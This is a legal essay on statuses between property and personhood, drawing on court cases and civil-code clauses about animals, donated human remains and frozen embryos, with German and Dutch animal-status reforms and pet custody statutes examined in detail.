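# Legal statuses between property and persons: what they have changed for animals, human remains and embryos, and what that suggests for AI

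## Property, persons and the space between them

Western legal systems sort what they deal with into persons, such as human beings and companies, which hold rights and usually duties in their own names, and things, which persons can own, sell and use. Since the nineteenth century, courts and legislatures have declared that a few kinds of entity, chiefly animals, dead human bodies and embryos, are not ordinary property, without making them persons. Lawyers have several names for this position, including "quasi-property" and "interim category"; intermediate status is a convenient general term. Some writers now want a similar status for advanced AI systems.

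Three court cases show what such a status looks like in practice. In April 2013 a German woman was walking her husband's dog, a Jack Russell cross, when a wolfhound jumped over a garden fence and badly injured it. The vet's bill came to €4,177.59. The husband sued, and Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided the case in *Schadensersatz bei Verletzung eines Tieres* ("Compensation for injury to an animal", 2015). The judges treated the bite as negligent damage to the husband's property. But if the wolfhound had wrecked his bicycle, and the repair had cost far more than the bicycle was worth, he could normally have claimed only its value. He got €3,000 towards the dog's treatment, although dogs of that sort sell for very little.

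The second case concerns Cedric Lodge, who managed the morgue at Harvard Medical School. He cut up bodies that donors had left for teaching and research, took the parts home and sold them. He pleaded guilty to moving stolen goods across state lines, so the criminal law treated the body parts as goods, and a federal judge sentenced him to 96 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Pennsylvania, *Former Harvard Morgue Manager And Wife Sentenced For Trafficking Stolen Human Remains*, 2025). Forty-seven relatives of donors also sued Harvard, alleging negligence, emotional distress, interference with remains and other wrongs. None sued as the owner of stolen property. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court let claims against the university go ahead because the law required it to see that the donated bodies were handled, and finally buried or cremated, with dignity (*Anne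 Weiss vs. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, 2025). In August 2026, Harvard agreed to pay $53 million, subject to a court's approval (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Harvard agrees to $53 million settlement in body parts theft scandal*, 2026).

When Mary Sue and Junior Davis divorced in Tennessee, seven of their embryos were frozen in a Knoxville fertility clinic. The trial judge decided that the embryos were human beings and gave Mary Sue "custody". An appeal court gave the couple joint control instead, on reasoning that came close to treating the embryos as property. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that the embryos were neither persons nor property, but "occupy an interim category that entitles them to special respect". The former spouses had no true property interest in them, only an interest "in the nature of ownership", meaning the power to decide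 what would happen to them.

### Where the division comes from

Lawyers often trace the split between persons and things to ancient Rome, but the legal theorist Visa Kurki thinks this is mostly a misreading. The jurist Gaius, writing around 160 AD, did divide his textbook into persons, things and actions (roughly, lawsuits). But Kurki explains in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* that this was probably a way of arranging the material. Gaius's law of persons was a law of statuses: who was Roman, who was free, who was under the power of the head of a family. Slaves appear under both persons and things. In the course materials *Animal Rights Law* (2026), Felix Aiwanger of the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg likewise describes Roman slaves as having a hybrid status, persons because they were human and things because they had a master.

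According to Kurki, the strict version came much later. In the sixteenth century, the French jurist Hugues Doneau made *persona* a technical term for someone with a full set of civil statuses, and the German jurist Hermann Vultejus seems to have been the first to conclude that slaves were not persons at all. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius distinguished persons, to whom rights belong, from things, over which rights extend. Leibniz then treated person, thing, act and right as the simple elements of law, like the triangle and circle in geometry. Kant gave the distinction the moral meaning it still has, in which persons have dignity and things only a price. Friedrich Carl von Savigny equated legal personality with the capacity to hold rights. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought these ideas into English legal theory through lectures he began giving in London in 1829. The German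 Civil Code still has a part on persons, followed by one that was called simply "Things" until 1990.

History suggests that the law does not sort everything into either persons or things, though many lawyers hold that whatever is not a person is a thing. If they were right, an intermediate status would be impossible. A medieval outlaw in England or Sweden lost the protection that persons have, yet nobody could own him, and a court would neither have forbidden his sale nor enforced it. Slaves in the American South were treated as both things and persons, since they were property but could also stand trial for crimes.

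Kurki's solution is to define a legal thing as something that people can own, rather than as anything that is not a person. The broader definition groups cars and dogs with numbers and quarks, so a lawyer learns almost nothing from it. Under the narrower definition, the rules on sale and theft apply to things, which is why taking a dog can be theft while taking a child is kidnapping.

### What owners may not do

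If a thing is just something that can be owned, calling something a thing does not fully settle what its owner may do with it, because ownership has limits. The owner of a banana may eat it, but a legislature can forbid the owner of a master painting to destroy it, and the owner of a listed building in England needs consent to demolish it. Both can still sell what they own. Nobody thinks these limits make the building a person, or something between property and a person.

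Laws against cruelty to animals likewise forbid owners to do certain things to their animals, but the animals remain property. Even slavery had rules of this kind, at least on paper. Under the South Carolina Slave Code of 1740, anyone who wilfully murdered a slave, including the slave's master, forfeited £700.

Legislators can therefore protect an entity heavily without changing its status, or announce a new status without changing anyone's obligations. A statute that combines protection with a new status contains a status clause, the sentence that declares the entity special, and one or more attached rules, which change what someone must do or can claim. Readers tend to notice the clause, but the rules may account for all of the statute's practical effect, and the only way to find out is to examine the two separately.

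### Rights, duties, standing and remedies

A duty is a legal requirement to do something or to refrain from it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use "right" for quite different legal positions. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, gives the example of Jane, who has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her window in the sense that nothing forbids it. This right is only a liberty, so the neighbour may still put up a tall fence. If the neighbour had a duty to leave the view open, Jane would have a claim-right, which is a right that corresponds to someone else's duty.

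Theorists disagree about what makes someone the holder of a claim-right. If Maria owes Ali money, the will theory says Ali holds a right because he controls the duty: he can demand payment or let her off. The interest theory says he holds it because the duty serves his interests. Both theories give Ali a right, but they differ on dogs. Dogs cannot enforce or waive duties, so will theorists generally deny that they have rights. On the interest theory, a dog protected by a cruelty statute already has a right, even though it is still property. Both sides can still agree about who owes what, which makes the dispute less important here.

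On the interest theory, one can also hold a right without being able to enforce it. Enforcement requires standing, which is the entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court, and a remedy, which is what the court or another authority can order when someone breaks a duty. A duty can exist without either. Aiwanger's students consider a fashion designer who leaves a house and a bank account to his cat. Under German law, a will can oblige an heir to do something without giving anyone else a right to the performance, so the designer can require his heirs to care for the cat, but the cat will own nothing. In every American state, he could instead set up a trust with the cat as its beneficiary. A trustee would manage the money, and an enforcer appointed by a court could hold the trustee to the terms. Both arrangements give someone a duty to look after the cat, but the American one also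 gives another person the power to enforce it.

### Personhood in parts

On the traditional view, which Kurki calls orthodox, a legal person is anything that holds rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. This definition soon runs into problems. If rights are enough, then protected animals are persons, which hardly any lawyers believe. If both rights and duties are necessary, as a New York court held in 2014 when it rejected a case brought on behalf of a chimpanzee, then babies are not persons. If the capacity to own property and make contracts is enough, then someone could be a legal person even if anyone were free to kill them.

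Kurki proposes instead that personhood is a bundle of legal positions, called incidents. An entity can hold some of them without the others, and it counts as a person when it holds enough. Even a newborn can hold the passive incidents, but the active ones require an ability to act within the law. The table shows which incidents a human infant and an owned animal hold in a typical Western legal system.

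| Incident | Infant | Owned animal |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Strong | Weak: some protection from maltreatment |
| Benefiting from contracts and similar special rights | Yes | Generally no |
| Owning property | Yes | No |
| Being immune from ownership | Yes | No |
| Standing in court | Yes, through a representative | Usually no |
| Status as the victim of a crime | Yes | Usually no |
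| Suffering a harm that the law recognises as its own | Yes | Usually no |
| Exercising these positions without a representative | No | No |
| Legal responsibility for its own conduct | No | No |

A cat with an American trust fund has gained a little legal status without becoming a person. Married women gained much more. The old common law merged much of their legal identity into their husbands', and over a long time they moved from that position towards full personhood. The orthodox view has trouble describing either change because it treats legal personhood as all or nothing.

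Kurki admits that the bundle theory has problems. It draws no sharp line between persons and everything else, and its defenders have to explain how something can hold rights without being a person. It also fits awkwardly with the many legal languages in which the word for a legal person is "subject of rights". As a compromise, Kurki calls anything with rights or duties a legal subject and keeps "person" for an entity with a large share of the bundle. The lack of a sharp line matters little for comparing statuses. The theory still lets us ask which incidents of personhood a reform granted, and whether it gave the entity standing or only a kinder description. Scholars who want a recognised third category have to answer the same question.

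Some American campaigners have gone further and sought personhood itself, by petitioning for habeas corpus (the procedure for challenging unlawful detention) on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. They have failed so far. New York's highest court refused in 2022 to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo (SBS). Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants in January 2025 (ABA Journal, *Animal Law*), and Michigan's Supreme Court denied an appeal on behalf of zoo chimpanzees in July 2026 (Pluta 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). A case for two elephants in Honolulu reached Hawaii's highest court in November 2026 and awaits a decision (Blooloop 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*).

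### Five questions for each reform

Short of personhood, the reforms differ so much in wording and setting that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

A declaration that embryos deserve respect does not by itself oblige anyone in particular. In the Harvard morgue case, the judges had to work out the university's obligations. They refused to hold it liable for Lodge's crimes, because selling faces and skin was not part of his job. But they found that it had its own duties to oversee him and to put proper controls over the morgue.

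*What must they do, or not do?* Paying a vet's bill is a definite act, but a court has to decide what "respect" and "dignity" require. The Massachusetts judges had plenty of facts to help them decide, because buyers had walked into the morgue during working hours to choose what they wanted.

In all three cases, the entity with the special status could not enforce that status itself. The dog's owner sued over the dog, and relatives sued over the dead. The Davises fought each other over their embryos, and once the Tennessee Supreme Court had ruled that the embryos were not persons, nobody had a claim to speak for them.

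A court or authority may be able to order compensation, return, an injunction or punishment. The German court that set the €3,000 started from the roughly €1,000 a year that the dog cost to keep, and supposed that a sensible owner of a dog of average abilities and charm would spend three times that on treatment. The Bundesgerichtshof let the figure stand but warned against using the multiple as a formula in other cases. Even people entitled to sue may be blocked by a legal immunity. American law on body donation exempts from liability those who try in good faith to comply with it. A trial judge dismissed all the relatives' lawsuits on that ground, but the higher court revived the claims against Harvard and the director of its donation programme.

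*Would the result have been the same without the status clause?* This is by far the hardest of the five questions, because nobody can rerun a case under a different statute. In the dog's case, § 90a of the German Civil Code says that animals are not things, but that the rules on things apply to them unless the law provides otherwise. The judges used the second part to treat the injury as damage to property. The extra money came from a separate provision, § 251, under which recoverable treatment costs may far exceed the animal's value. If the law had contained § 251 but not the declaration that animals are not things, the husband would probably still have got his €3,000. However, legislators enacted the declaration and the rule on vets' bills in the same reform, based on a view of animals as fellow creatures that feel pain, and the judges relied on that view to explain why a purely economic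 calculation was inadequate. Nobody knows whether parliament would have passed the rule without the declaration.

The Tennessee judges wrote that whether embryos are property was "not an altogether helpful question", and they turned to the former spouses' constitutional right to privacy, which covers the choice to have children or not. But their classification had one large effect, which was to exclude the trial judge's view that the embryos were children. The court expected that view, had it survived, to outlaw in vitro fertilisation programmes in the state. It would also have required judges to decide every dispute over embryos by what was best for the "child", whatever the couple had agreed.

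## Civil codes that say animals are not things

In 1988, Austria became the first country to write into its civil code that animals are not things. In the translation on Global Animal Law's *Animal laws at national level*, the provision, § 285a, begins: "Animals are not things; they are protected by special laws." It then applies the rules on things to animals wherever no contrary rule exists. Germany followed in 1990 with § 90a, the provision applied in the case of the Jack Russell cross. In 2026, Aiwanger counted 18 states with a clause of this kind, most of them in Europe. His list also includes Kazakhstan, Colombia and the Canadian province of Quebec.

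Like § 90a, the usual clause provides that animals are not things but that the rules on things still apply to them. Aiwanger finds it surprising that a text with such "incongruous content" spread so widely, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Animals in the Law* (2025).

German legislators had practical reasons for the second half. The Bundestag committee that settled the wording explained in its *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (1990) ("Recommendation and Report of the Legal Affairs Committee") that people had to be able to keep trading in animals. It also considered theft and criminal damage, which are offences against things. If dogs had stopped being things, someone who stole one might have escaped conviction, because German criminal courts may not extend an offence by analogy. The committee decided that the ban on analogy was no obstacle, because the new provision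 itself required courts to apply the rules on things.

The table compares seven versions.

| Code | What animals are | Which rules apply to them |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Not things; special laws protect them | The rules on things, if no contrary rule exists |
| Germany | Not things; special laws protect them | The rules on things, with the necessary modifications, unless other law provides otherwise |
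| Switzerland | Not objects | The rules on objects, where no special provisions exist for animals |
| Netherlands | Not things | The rules on things, within the limits of statute, unwritten law, public order and public morality |
| France | Living beings gifted with sentience | The law of goods, subject to the laws that protect animals |
| Belgium | Beings with feelings and biological needs, distinct from objects and from persons | The rules on physical objects, within the limits of animal protection law and public order |
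| Spain | Living beings endowed with sensitivity | The law of goods and things, so far as it suits their nature and the laws that protect them |

Switzerland's version, Article 641a of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), has been in force since 2003 and is the plainest. The French article does not state that animals are not things, so the figure of 18 covers a more varied group of texts than it first appears to. Belgium's code, in force since 2021, goes furthest in its wording. It separates objects from animals and both from persons, and the papers that accompanied the bill describe animals as a third category. But another article defines goods as everything that people can own, and Bernet Kempers (2021) points out in *Neither persons nor things* that this implies animals are still fully goods.

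Dutch law divides goods into things and patrimonial rights, meaning rights with a money value. Its civil code says animals are not things, but they are still goods, so on a very strict reading they could only be patrimonial rights.

The second half of Spain's clause may turn out to be stronger than the German equivalent, because a Spanish judge can ask directly whether a property rule suits the nature of the animal, while a German judge who wants to set the rule aside must rely on some other provision. Czech judges can ask the same question under a similar clause. *Questioning Animals’ Status as Objects of Property Rights* (Nedić and Klasiček, 2023) gives the wording of all three.

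*The Legal Status of Animals in the French Civil Code* (Neumann, 2015) describes the French text's difficult passage through parliament. The country's Rural Code had recognised animals as sentient since 1976, and a 1999 Act had distinguished them from inert objects in the Civil Code. In 2013 an animal charity collected hundreds of thousands of signatures to put animals in a separate category, but President François Hollande saw no need for one. In April 2014 Jean Glavany, a former agriculture minister, added the clause to a bill on simplifying the law. The main farmers' federation feared a wave of lawsuits against breeders, and the Senate rejected the clause by a large margin before the final vote on 28 January 2015. The amendment left animals under the law of property, and Neumann calls it merely symbolic.

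### What Germany enacted alongside the clause

The sentence "animals are not things" was a late addition to the German reform. The government's bill had a blander provision, which placed animals under the special protection of the law. The committee objected that the code had no comparable sentence even for human beings, and it borrowed the Austrian formula instead. The bill already contained the practical changes, in much the wording that the committee finally approved, so the rules on vets' bills and debt did not depend on that particular sentence. However, the government had always meant them to accompany some statement about the status of animals.

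Two of these attached rules changed what people could claim. The first, on vets' bills, helped the owner of the Jack Russell cross. Under the sentence added to § 251(2) of the Civil Code, the cost of treatment is not disproportionate merely because it greatly exceeds the animal's value.

The other rule protects pets from their owners' creditors. It was originally § 811c of the Code of Civil Procedure and is now § 811(1) no. 8. Before 1990 the exemption covered only animals worth up to 500 Deutschmarks (about €256), so a creditor could take a pedigree dog. The reform extended it to every animal debtors keep at home for non-commercial reasons, whatever its price. A creditor could still ask the court to allow the seizure of a very valuable animal if the exemption would cause the creditor hardship that neither animal protection nor the debtor's interests could justify.

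Two further additions were vaguer. Since 1990, § 903, which describes an owner's powers, has required animal owners to observe the special provisions that protect animals, which they already had to obey. The Social Democrats (SPD), then in opposition, called the new sentence a statement of policy without legal consequences, and the governing parties replied that it would raise public awareness. The second addition was to § 765a of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a court protect a debtor from unduly harsh enforcement. When a measure affects an animal, the court must now also weigh people's responsibility for the animal. The upper house had wanted to remove this requirement as unnecessary and too vague.

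The SPD voted against the whole package except a change to the Animal Protection Act that allowed judges to provisionally ban people from keeping animals, a measure that required no new legal status. The Greens abstained on the bill and voted against § 90a because they wanted animals to become legal subjects, with human trustees to exercise their rights, and wanted animal welfare organisations to be able to sue. The 1990 Act gave nobody that power. The rules on vet's bills and seizure protect an animal only through a person who wants to keep it, because the owner claims the bill and the debtor resists the seizure.

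### A €175 dog and a €2,200 bill

The clearest example of the rule's effect on treatment costs is a case that a Munich court decided in December 2013. Monika Andreß, a judge and the court's press officer, described it in *Hund Pauli beim Tanken* ("Pauli the dog at the petrol station", 2014). A woman left her dog outside a petrol station shop with his retractable lead wound round a rubbish bin. Pauli was an eight-year-old terrier cross whom she had got from an animal shelter for €175. A small car squeezed past the entrance and hit him, damaging the ligaments of his hind legs and breaking two bones in his foot. The operation cost €2,200.

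The driver refused to pay. He argued that he had not noticed the dog, that the woman had tied the dog up badly, and that the bill was disproportionate for an old animal with other illnesses. The judge accepted only the second argument. She held that an animal's price and age matter little in deciding whether a bill is proportionate, and that the chance of successful treatment matters more. Vets could treat Pauli's injuries without great risk and expected a full recovery, so the whole €2,200 was recoverable in principle. She then deducted a quarter because the owner should have tied the dog further from the traffic, and ordered the driver to pay €1,650.

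German courts generally treat a car repair as disproportionate once it costs more than about 130% of the car's value. If we take the €175 as Pauli's market value, the same limit would be €227.50, far below the €2,200 bill. Under the rules for things, the owner would not get even €227.50, because a disproportionate bill normally reduces the claim to the value of the thing, as the Bundesgerichtshof explained in its 2015 judgment on the Jack Russell cross. For animals, the person at fault still owes the proportionate part of the bill, which is how that dog's owner could recover most of his. The 1990 rule therefore raised the limit and also reduced what owners lose by exceeding it.

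| What happened | Recoverable loss | After the 25% deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pauli injured and treated | €2,200 | €1,650 |
| An object worth €175 with the same repair bill | €175 | €131.25 |
| Pauli killed outright | About €175 | About €131 |

The last row follows from the general German rule on dead animals, which compensates the owner for the animal's market value or the price of a similar one, and sometimes for the cost of burial. Bernet Kempers notes the strange result that you will usually pay less if your dog kills a neighbour's cat than if it only injures the cat.

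There is still a limit on the treatment costs an owner can recover for an injured animal. Courts consider the prospects of treatment, how badly the defendant behaved and how close the owner was to the animal. In 1997 a court in Bielefeld set the limit at around €1,500 for a cat with no market value. The committee had considered a fixed test, borrowed from Austria, based on what a sensible owner in the same position would have spent, but it preferred to give judges more discretion.

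It is less clear how much of this was new in 1990. The SPD argued that the courts had already practically solved the problem of vets' bills. The governing parties answered that the rulings were inconsistent and that parliament had to decide. If both were right, the rule mainly gave all owners what some were already getting from the courts.

### Where German property law still applied

The same committee considered and rejected compensation for owners whose animals die. It saw no reason to pay for mere sentimental value. It also rejected a special claim for the owner's distress, noting that even people who lose a close relative receive such damages only in exceptional cases, such as when the shock makes them ill.

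In 2012 Germany's highest civil court heard a claim of that exceptional kind. A tractor had run over a dog, and the dog's owner had developed a severe depressive episode. The judges refused compensation. Aiwanger, who uses the case in his course, says the legislators' decision of 1990 stood in the way, but he thinks a later constitutional clause on animals now calls for a different answer. A lower court in Wiesbaden had dealt with a similar claim the year before, and the judge mentioned § 90a only to add that it does not make animals equal to humans.

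In another 2012 case, the highest civil court even used the clause to apply property law to animals. It had to decide which rules govern bailiffs who remove animals from a debtor's premises, a question on which lower courts had disagreed. The judges applied the rules on movable things, citing the last sentence of § 90a, which extends those rules to animals. The lawyer Patrick Bruns criticised them for relying on the very provision that was supposed to make animals special. Bailiffs must still follow animal protection law during the removal, and may not have unsold animals destroyed, as they may with unsold furniture.

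Pets' exemption from seizure has limits too. In 2007 a Berlin court allowed the seizure of a woman's koi carp and parrots. They were her only valuable property, and the judges applied the exception for expensive animals despite her emotional bond with the animals.

### The Dutch clause on its own

Dutch legislators changed the status of animals in the Civil Code but changed nothing else in private law. They did so because they held that animals have intrinsic value, or value apart from their use to people. This idea had guided Dutch animal legislation since a government memorandum of 1981. The explanatory note to the bill also said that equating animals with things clashed with people's natural sense of what is right.

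The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2018 that the legislators who wrote the clause had wanted to subject the treatment of animals to suitable norms without taking animals out of property law. The judges observed that if the legislators had wanted to take animals out of property law, they would have made them subjects of law. The Attorney General called the provision "a symbolic deed of political correctness".

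Dutch cases about vets' bills suggest that courts could make generous awards without a special rule like Germany's. In 2005 a court in Zwolle heard a claim for a cat that was worth less than €50 and had cost more than €1,000 to treat. Dutch law had no equivalent of the German rule and did not yet say that animals are not things. The judge still awarded the full amount, reasoning that cats and dogs have an emotional role in a family and that one cat cannot simply replace another. Dutch damages law covers reasonable costs, and a judge could count such a bill as reasonable without any change to the cat's status.

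Dutch owners whose animals are killed do as badly as German owners. In 2013 the owners of a dog that another dog had killed told a court in Limburg that years of training had made their dog more valuable. The judge disagreed, valued it at €100 less than they had paid, and awarded nothing for their sadness. Dutch pets were also less protected from creditors than German ones. When Bernet Kempers wrote, nothing in the law prevented a bailiff from seizing a pet, though the bailiffs' association advised against it. A family in the town of Bergen lost their dog this way in 2018. Parliament was considering a bill to exempt pets, which would have been unnecessary if the civil code's clause on animals had already protected them.

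### What came first

Bernet Kempers examined whether such clauses have any effect in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Belgium. She first compared their wording, the papers and debates that led to them, and how each country's public law treats animals. She then read court decisions in three areas where the law treats animals as goods: the division of property after a separation, compensation for harm, and seizure for debt. She discusses selected judgments rather than counting all of them, so her study is better evidence of what judges have been willing to do than of how often they do it.

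Many of the favourable rulings are older than the clauses, including the one about the Zwolle cat. In Antwerp, before Belgium had a clause, another person's dogs attacked a dog worth about €450, and its owner claimed more than €1,800 for treatment. The defendant argued that animals are goods. The judge replied that a dog cannot be equated with a piece of furniture, and that nobody could have required the owner to have it put down. A court in Ghent reasoned similarly about an old pony with a poor chance of recovery, holding that an owner's affection for an animal may well grow over time. In disputes between separating couples, favourable rulings also came before the clauses, and Bernet Kempers concludes that the clauses have had little influence on these disputes.

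The rules on debt also have separate origins. Belgium exempted pets from seizure long before it changed their status, to spare vulnerable people the shock of losing them. The same article lets a debtor keep one cow, or twelve sheep or goats, as well as a pig, twenty-four birds and a month's fodder, because legislators were worried about families going hungry. The four countries differ most on compensation for grief, and that difference comes from their general law of damages. French and Belgian courts had been awarding such compensation for the death of animals since the middle of the twentieth century, long before either country adopted its clause on the status of animals.

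This evidence supports the critics, who regard the clauses as symbolic. The Dutch lawyer Jelle Eric Jansen points out that owning a dog already differed from owning a football, because animal protection law limited what the dog's owner could do. If the limits come from other statutes, declaring that animals are not things adds nothing to them. The German SPD made much the same complaint in 1990.

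Bernet Kempers accepts most of the facts but draws a different conclusion. She thinks the clauses result from a change in how judges see animals and make that change explicit. She also thinks they are useful in private disputes. Animal protection statutes are public law, which the state enforces, while a quarrel over a vet's bill falls under private law. A clause in the civil code gives the judge in such a quarrel a reason to consider the owner's public duties. Without one, she argues, too much depends on the court's personal view of pets, since some judges treat a dog as a member of the family while others see no legal difference between a pet and a lamp.

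Her reply fits Germany better than the Netherlands. German judges do bring public law into private disputes. In the case of the Jack Russell cross, they cited the constitution and the Animal Protection Act, but they did so to interpret § 251(2), a rule parliament had written for injured animals. Dutch judges had no such rule, and Bernet Kempers did not find them using the idea of intrinsic value when assessing damages. She suspects they do not know about it, because the civil code does not mention it. None of the judgments on compensation and seizure that she describes gives an owner anything based on the clause alone.

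### A dog as baggage

In October 2019 a passenger called Felicísima flew with her mother from Buenos Aires to Barcelona. Their dog, Mona, was too big for the cabin, so Felicísima handed her over in a carrier to travel in the hold. Mona escaped on the way to the aircraft and was never found. Felicísima claimed €5,000 from the airline, Iberia, for her distress. Iberia admitted liability but offered no more than the limit for lost baggage, then 1,131 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or about €1,600 according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

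The limit comes from the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Spain had amended its code to recognise animals as living beings endowed with sensitivity by the time the Madrid court considered the claim. The judge doubted that losing such a being was comparable to losing a suitcase, and asked the EU's highest court whether pets fall outside the treaty's term "baggage".

The Spanish clause does not stop a pet from counting as baggage, according to the Court of Justice's *Sentenza della Corte (Settima Sezione)* (2025), the Italian text of the judgment. The judges began from the principle that a term in the treaty must have one meaning throughout the EU, whatever national law provides, so the clause did not affect the ruling. They accepted that people ordinarily use "baggage" for objects, but did not think this enough to exclude pets. The treaty covers the carriage of persons,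 baggage and cargo, and the judges read that list as complete. Since a pet is not a person, and nothing in the records of the negotiations suggested that the states had wanted to treat it as a passenger, the judges classed it as baggage.

The judges found support in the purpose of the treaty. It makes airlines pay for lost checked baggage even when they are not at fault, and in return limits the amount so that claims cannot paralyse their business. The limit covers distress as well as financial loss. A passenger who thinks it too low can, if the airline agrees, declare a higher value when handing over the baggage, and may have to pay extra. Felicísima had not declared a higher value.

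The Spanish judge had also pointed to Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which describes animals as sentient beings and requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare in fields such as transport. The judges agreed that animal welfare is an objective of general interest. But in their view, that objective governs how an airline treats an animal on the journey and does not prevent the animal from counting as baggage when compensation for its loss is calculated.

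The lawyer Marine Lercier criticized the ruling in *Sentient Companions Classified As Baggage* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Her best point is that the reasoning is circular. The earlier judgments about protecting airlines from ruinous claims concerned suitcases and similar items that were indisputably baggage, so they cannot help to decide whether a dog is baggage. She also doubts that a declaration of value, which depends on the airline's consent, can do much for someone who is grieving. She would have left pets outside the treaty's baggage rules, so that national courts could compensate distress without a limit.

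That would have suited owners in France or Spain, where courts award money for such distress. But it would also have removed the airline's liability without fault and left each owner's claim to the applicable national law. Under German or Dutch law, Felicísima could probably have claimed only Mona's market price, even though both civil codes state that animals are not things.

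## Pets when couples separate and when a pet is killed

When a couple separates, the ordinary rule in Europe and America is that a pet goes to its owner. If they own it together, a judge allots it to one of them, as with their other shared goods. In the four countries that Bernet Kempers studied, judges often begin by reminding the parties that animals fall under the rules on dividing goods, not the rules on children. American courts also treat pets as ordinary personal property, as Black (2023) explains in *Specialty*. The Animal Legal Defense Fund tells readers of *What To Do If You Are Involved in a Custody Battle* that most courts will award the animal to its legal owner.

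This rule leaves no room for visits, because nobody has a right to visit property that belongs to a former spouse. In 2002 a Pennsylvania appeal court rejected a man's claim to shared custody of a dog called Barney, comparing it to asking for a visiting schedule for a table or a lamp.

### Judges who bent the rule

Some judges have found ways round the rule without a statute on pets. In 2000 the Brussels Court of Appeal heard the case of a woman who wanted to keep walking the dog that now lived with her former partner. The judges recognised her attachment to the dog and gave her a "walking right" of one hour a week. She had been a joint owner, so the order was not a complete break with property law.

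The Antwerp Court of Appeal went further in 2019, before Belgium changed the status of animals in its civil code. A man wanted to see two dogs that he did not own. The court described the dogs as part of the family and as "quasi-goods", and held that he should have a dog with him for at least one week in every two months. However, the judges also found that the couple had made an oral agreement, and an agreement can bind the owner of any kind of property.

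Both rulings rested on a person's attachment to a dog, but other judges asked what would be best for the animal. In 2011 a court in Versailles placed a dog with the husband during a divorce because his house with a garden suited the dog's needs better. According to Bernet Kempers, no French court had previously made an animal's interest the explicit deciding factor in a divorce. The civil code did not yet describe animals as sentient, but the legal scholar Fabien Marchadier defended the ruling by arguing that the duties the Rural Code already imposed on animal owners apply in every setting, including a divorce.

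Two years later a Dutch court in Limburg compared a separated couple as dog owners. The woman had long experience with that type of dog, and the court doubted that the man could afford to keep it. The court gave her sole ownership because "the interests of the woman and dog together" outweighed his. In 2016 the higher regional court in Nuremberg heard a case in which a husband wanted two of the couple's dogs, which had all stayed with his wife. The judges treated the dogs as household goods but considered their welfare in deciding what was fair, and they kept the dogs together with the wife, who had been looking after them.

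An older German case comes closest to giving effect to a status clause. In 1996 a local court in Bad Mergentheim read § 90a of the Civil Code, which says that animals are not things, as recognising animals as fellow beings. The court concluded that people could not dispose of animals without considering their nature and feelings, and that the spouse who had not received the dog could be allowed to be with it at certain times. Few judges followed this reading. In 2003, with § 90a still in force, the Court of Appeal in Bamberg responded to a similar claim that the provisions on contact concern only children, and that creating such a right for pets would go beyond interpreting the law.

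Courts elsewhere refused visits for the same reason. A Belgian judge in Marche-en-Famenne held in 1995 that visits to a pet rested on a false analogy with children, and in 2005 the French appeal court in Besançon called the comparison "abusive". Dutch courts in The Hague, Zutphen and Gelderland also found no legal basis for a visiting schedule. When a court in Overrijssel dealt with such a schedule in 2016, however, it took the dog's interest into account and told the former partners that the dog seemed to be suffering from their behaviour.

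Concern for the animal can also be a reason to refuse visits. In 1999, a Brussels judge declined to order a kind of co-parenting because "the poor animal" would have to move every six months. Judges will tend to share a dog between its owners if they give weight to the owners' affection, but will often prefer one settled home if they give weight to the dog's welfare.

Some judges discuss the animal at length and then decide on other grounds. In 2014 the Court of Appeal in Stuttgart recorded that a Maltese called Babsi had wagged her tail at the wife during the hearing and stayed on the wife's lap. It found both spouses capable of caring for the dog, the husband because he had grown up with dogs and the wife because she had read about them and taken further training. But it held that the spouses' interest in enjoying their joint property should guide the decision, ahead of the dog's welfare.

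### The pet custody statutes

Legislators have since given judges an express test. Alaska passed the first American statute in 2016. Ten years later, the Animal Legal Defense Fund counted nine states and Washington, D.C., with such laws in *Illinois Law Expands “Pet Custody” Principles Beyond Marriage*. The Illinois Senate Democrats list the states as Alaska, California, Colorado, Delaware, Illinois, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island. Spain and the Canadian province of British Columbia have their own laws.

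People usually call these "pet custody" laws, and *Divorce Custody Laws by State & Province* (Arkow, 2026) lists them as laws that let courts award custody in the animals' best interests. Few of them go quite that far. Alaska's law, for example, uses neither "custody" nor "best interests". Under it, a judge "may" decide who owns an animal, "taking into consideration the well-being of the animal". The table compares seven of the laws.

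| Jurisdiction | In force | What the judge decides | The test | Animal's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 2017 | Sole or joint ownership | "taking into consideration the well-being of the animal" | Part of an optional power |
| Illinois | 2018 | Sole or joint ownership and responsibility | The judge "shall take into consideration the well-being of the companion animal" | Mandatory |
| California | 2019 | Sole or joint ownership, if a spouse asks | "taking into consideration the care of the pet animal" | Optional, and framed as care |
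| New Hampshire | 2019 | Care and ownership | "taking into consideration the animals' wellbeing" | Mandatory |
| New York | 2021 | Possession | The judge "shall consider the best interest of such animal" | Mandatory |
| Spain | 2022 | Care, contact and costs | The interests of the family members and the welfare of the animal | Mandatory, beside the family's interests |
| British Columbia | 2024 | Ownership or possession by one spouse | A list of factors, including how far each spouse cared for the animal | Not on the list as such |

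Even where the test is mandatory, the judge only has to consider the animal's welfare. None of the American laws in the table makes welfare decisive, and under most of them the judge still awards ownership. Spain's Law 17/2021 changed more. It added Article 94 bis to the Civil Code, under which a judge entrusts a pet to one or both spouses regardless of who owns it, and can give the other spouse time with it and divide the costs of its care. An owner can therefore keep title to a dog that lives with the other spouse. In British Columbia, by contrast, judges must not order spouses to share possession or declare them joint owners, so the refusal of visiting rights is now a statutory rule there.

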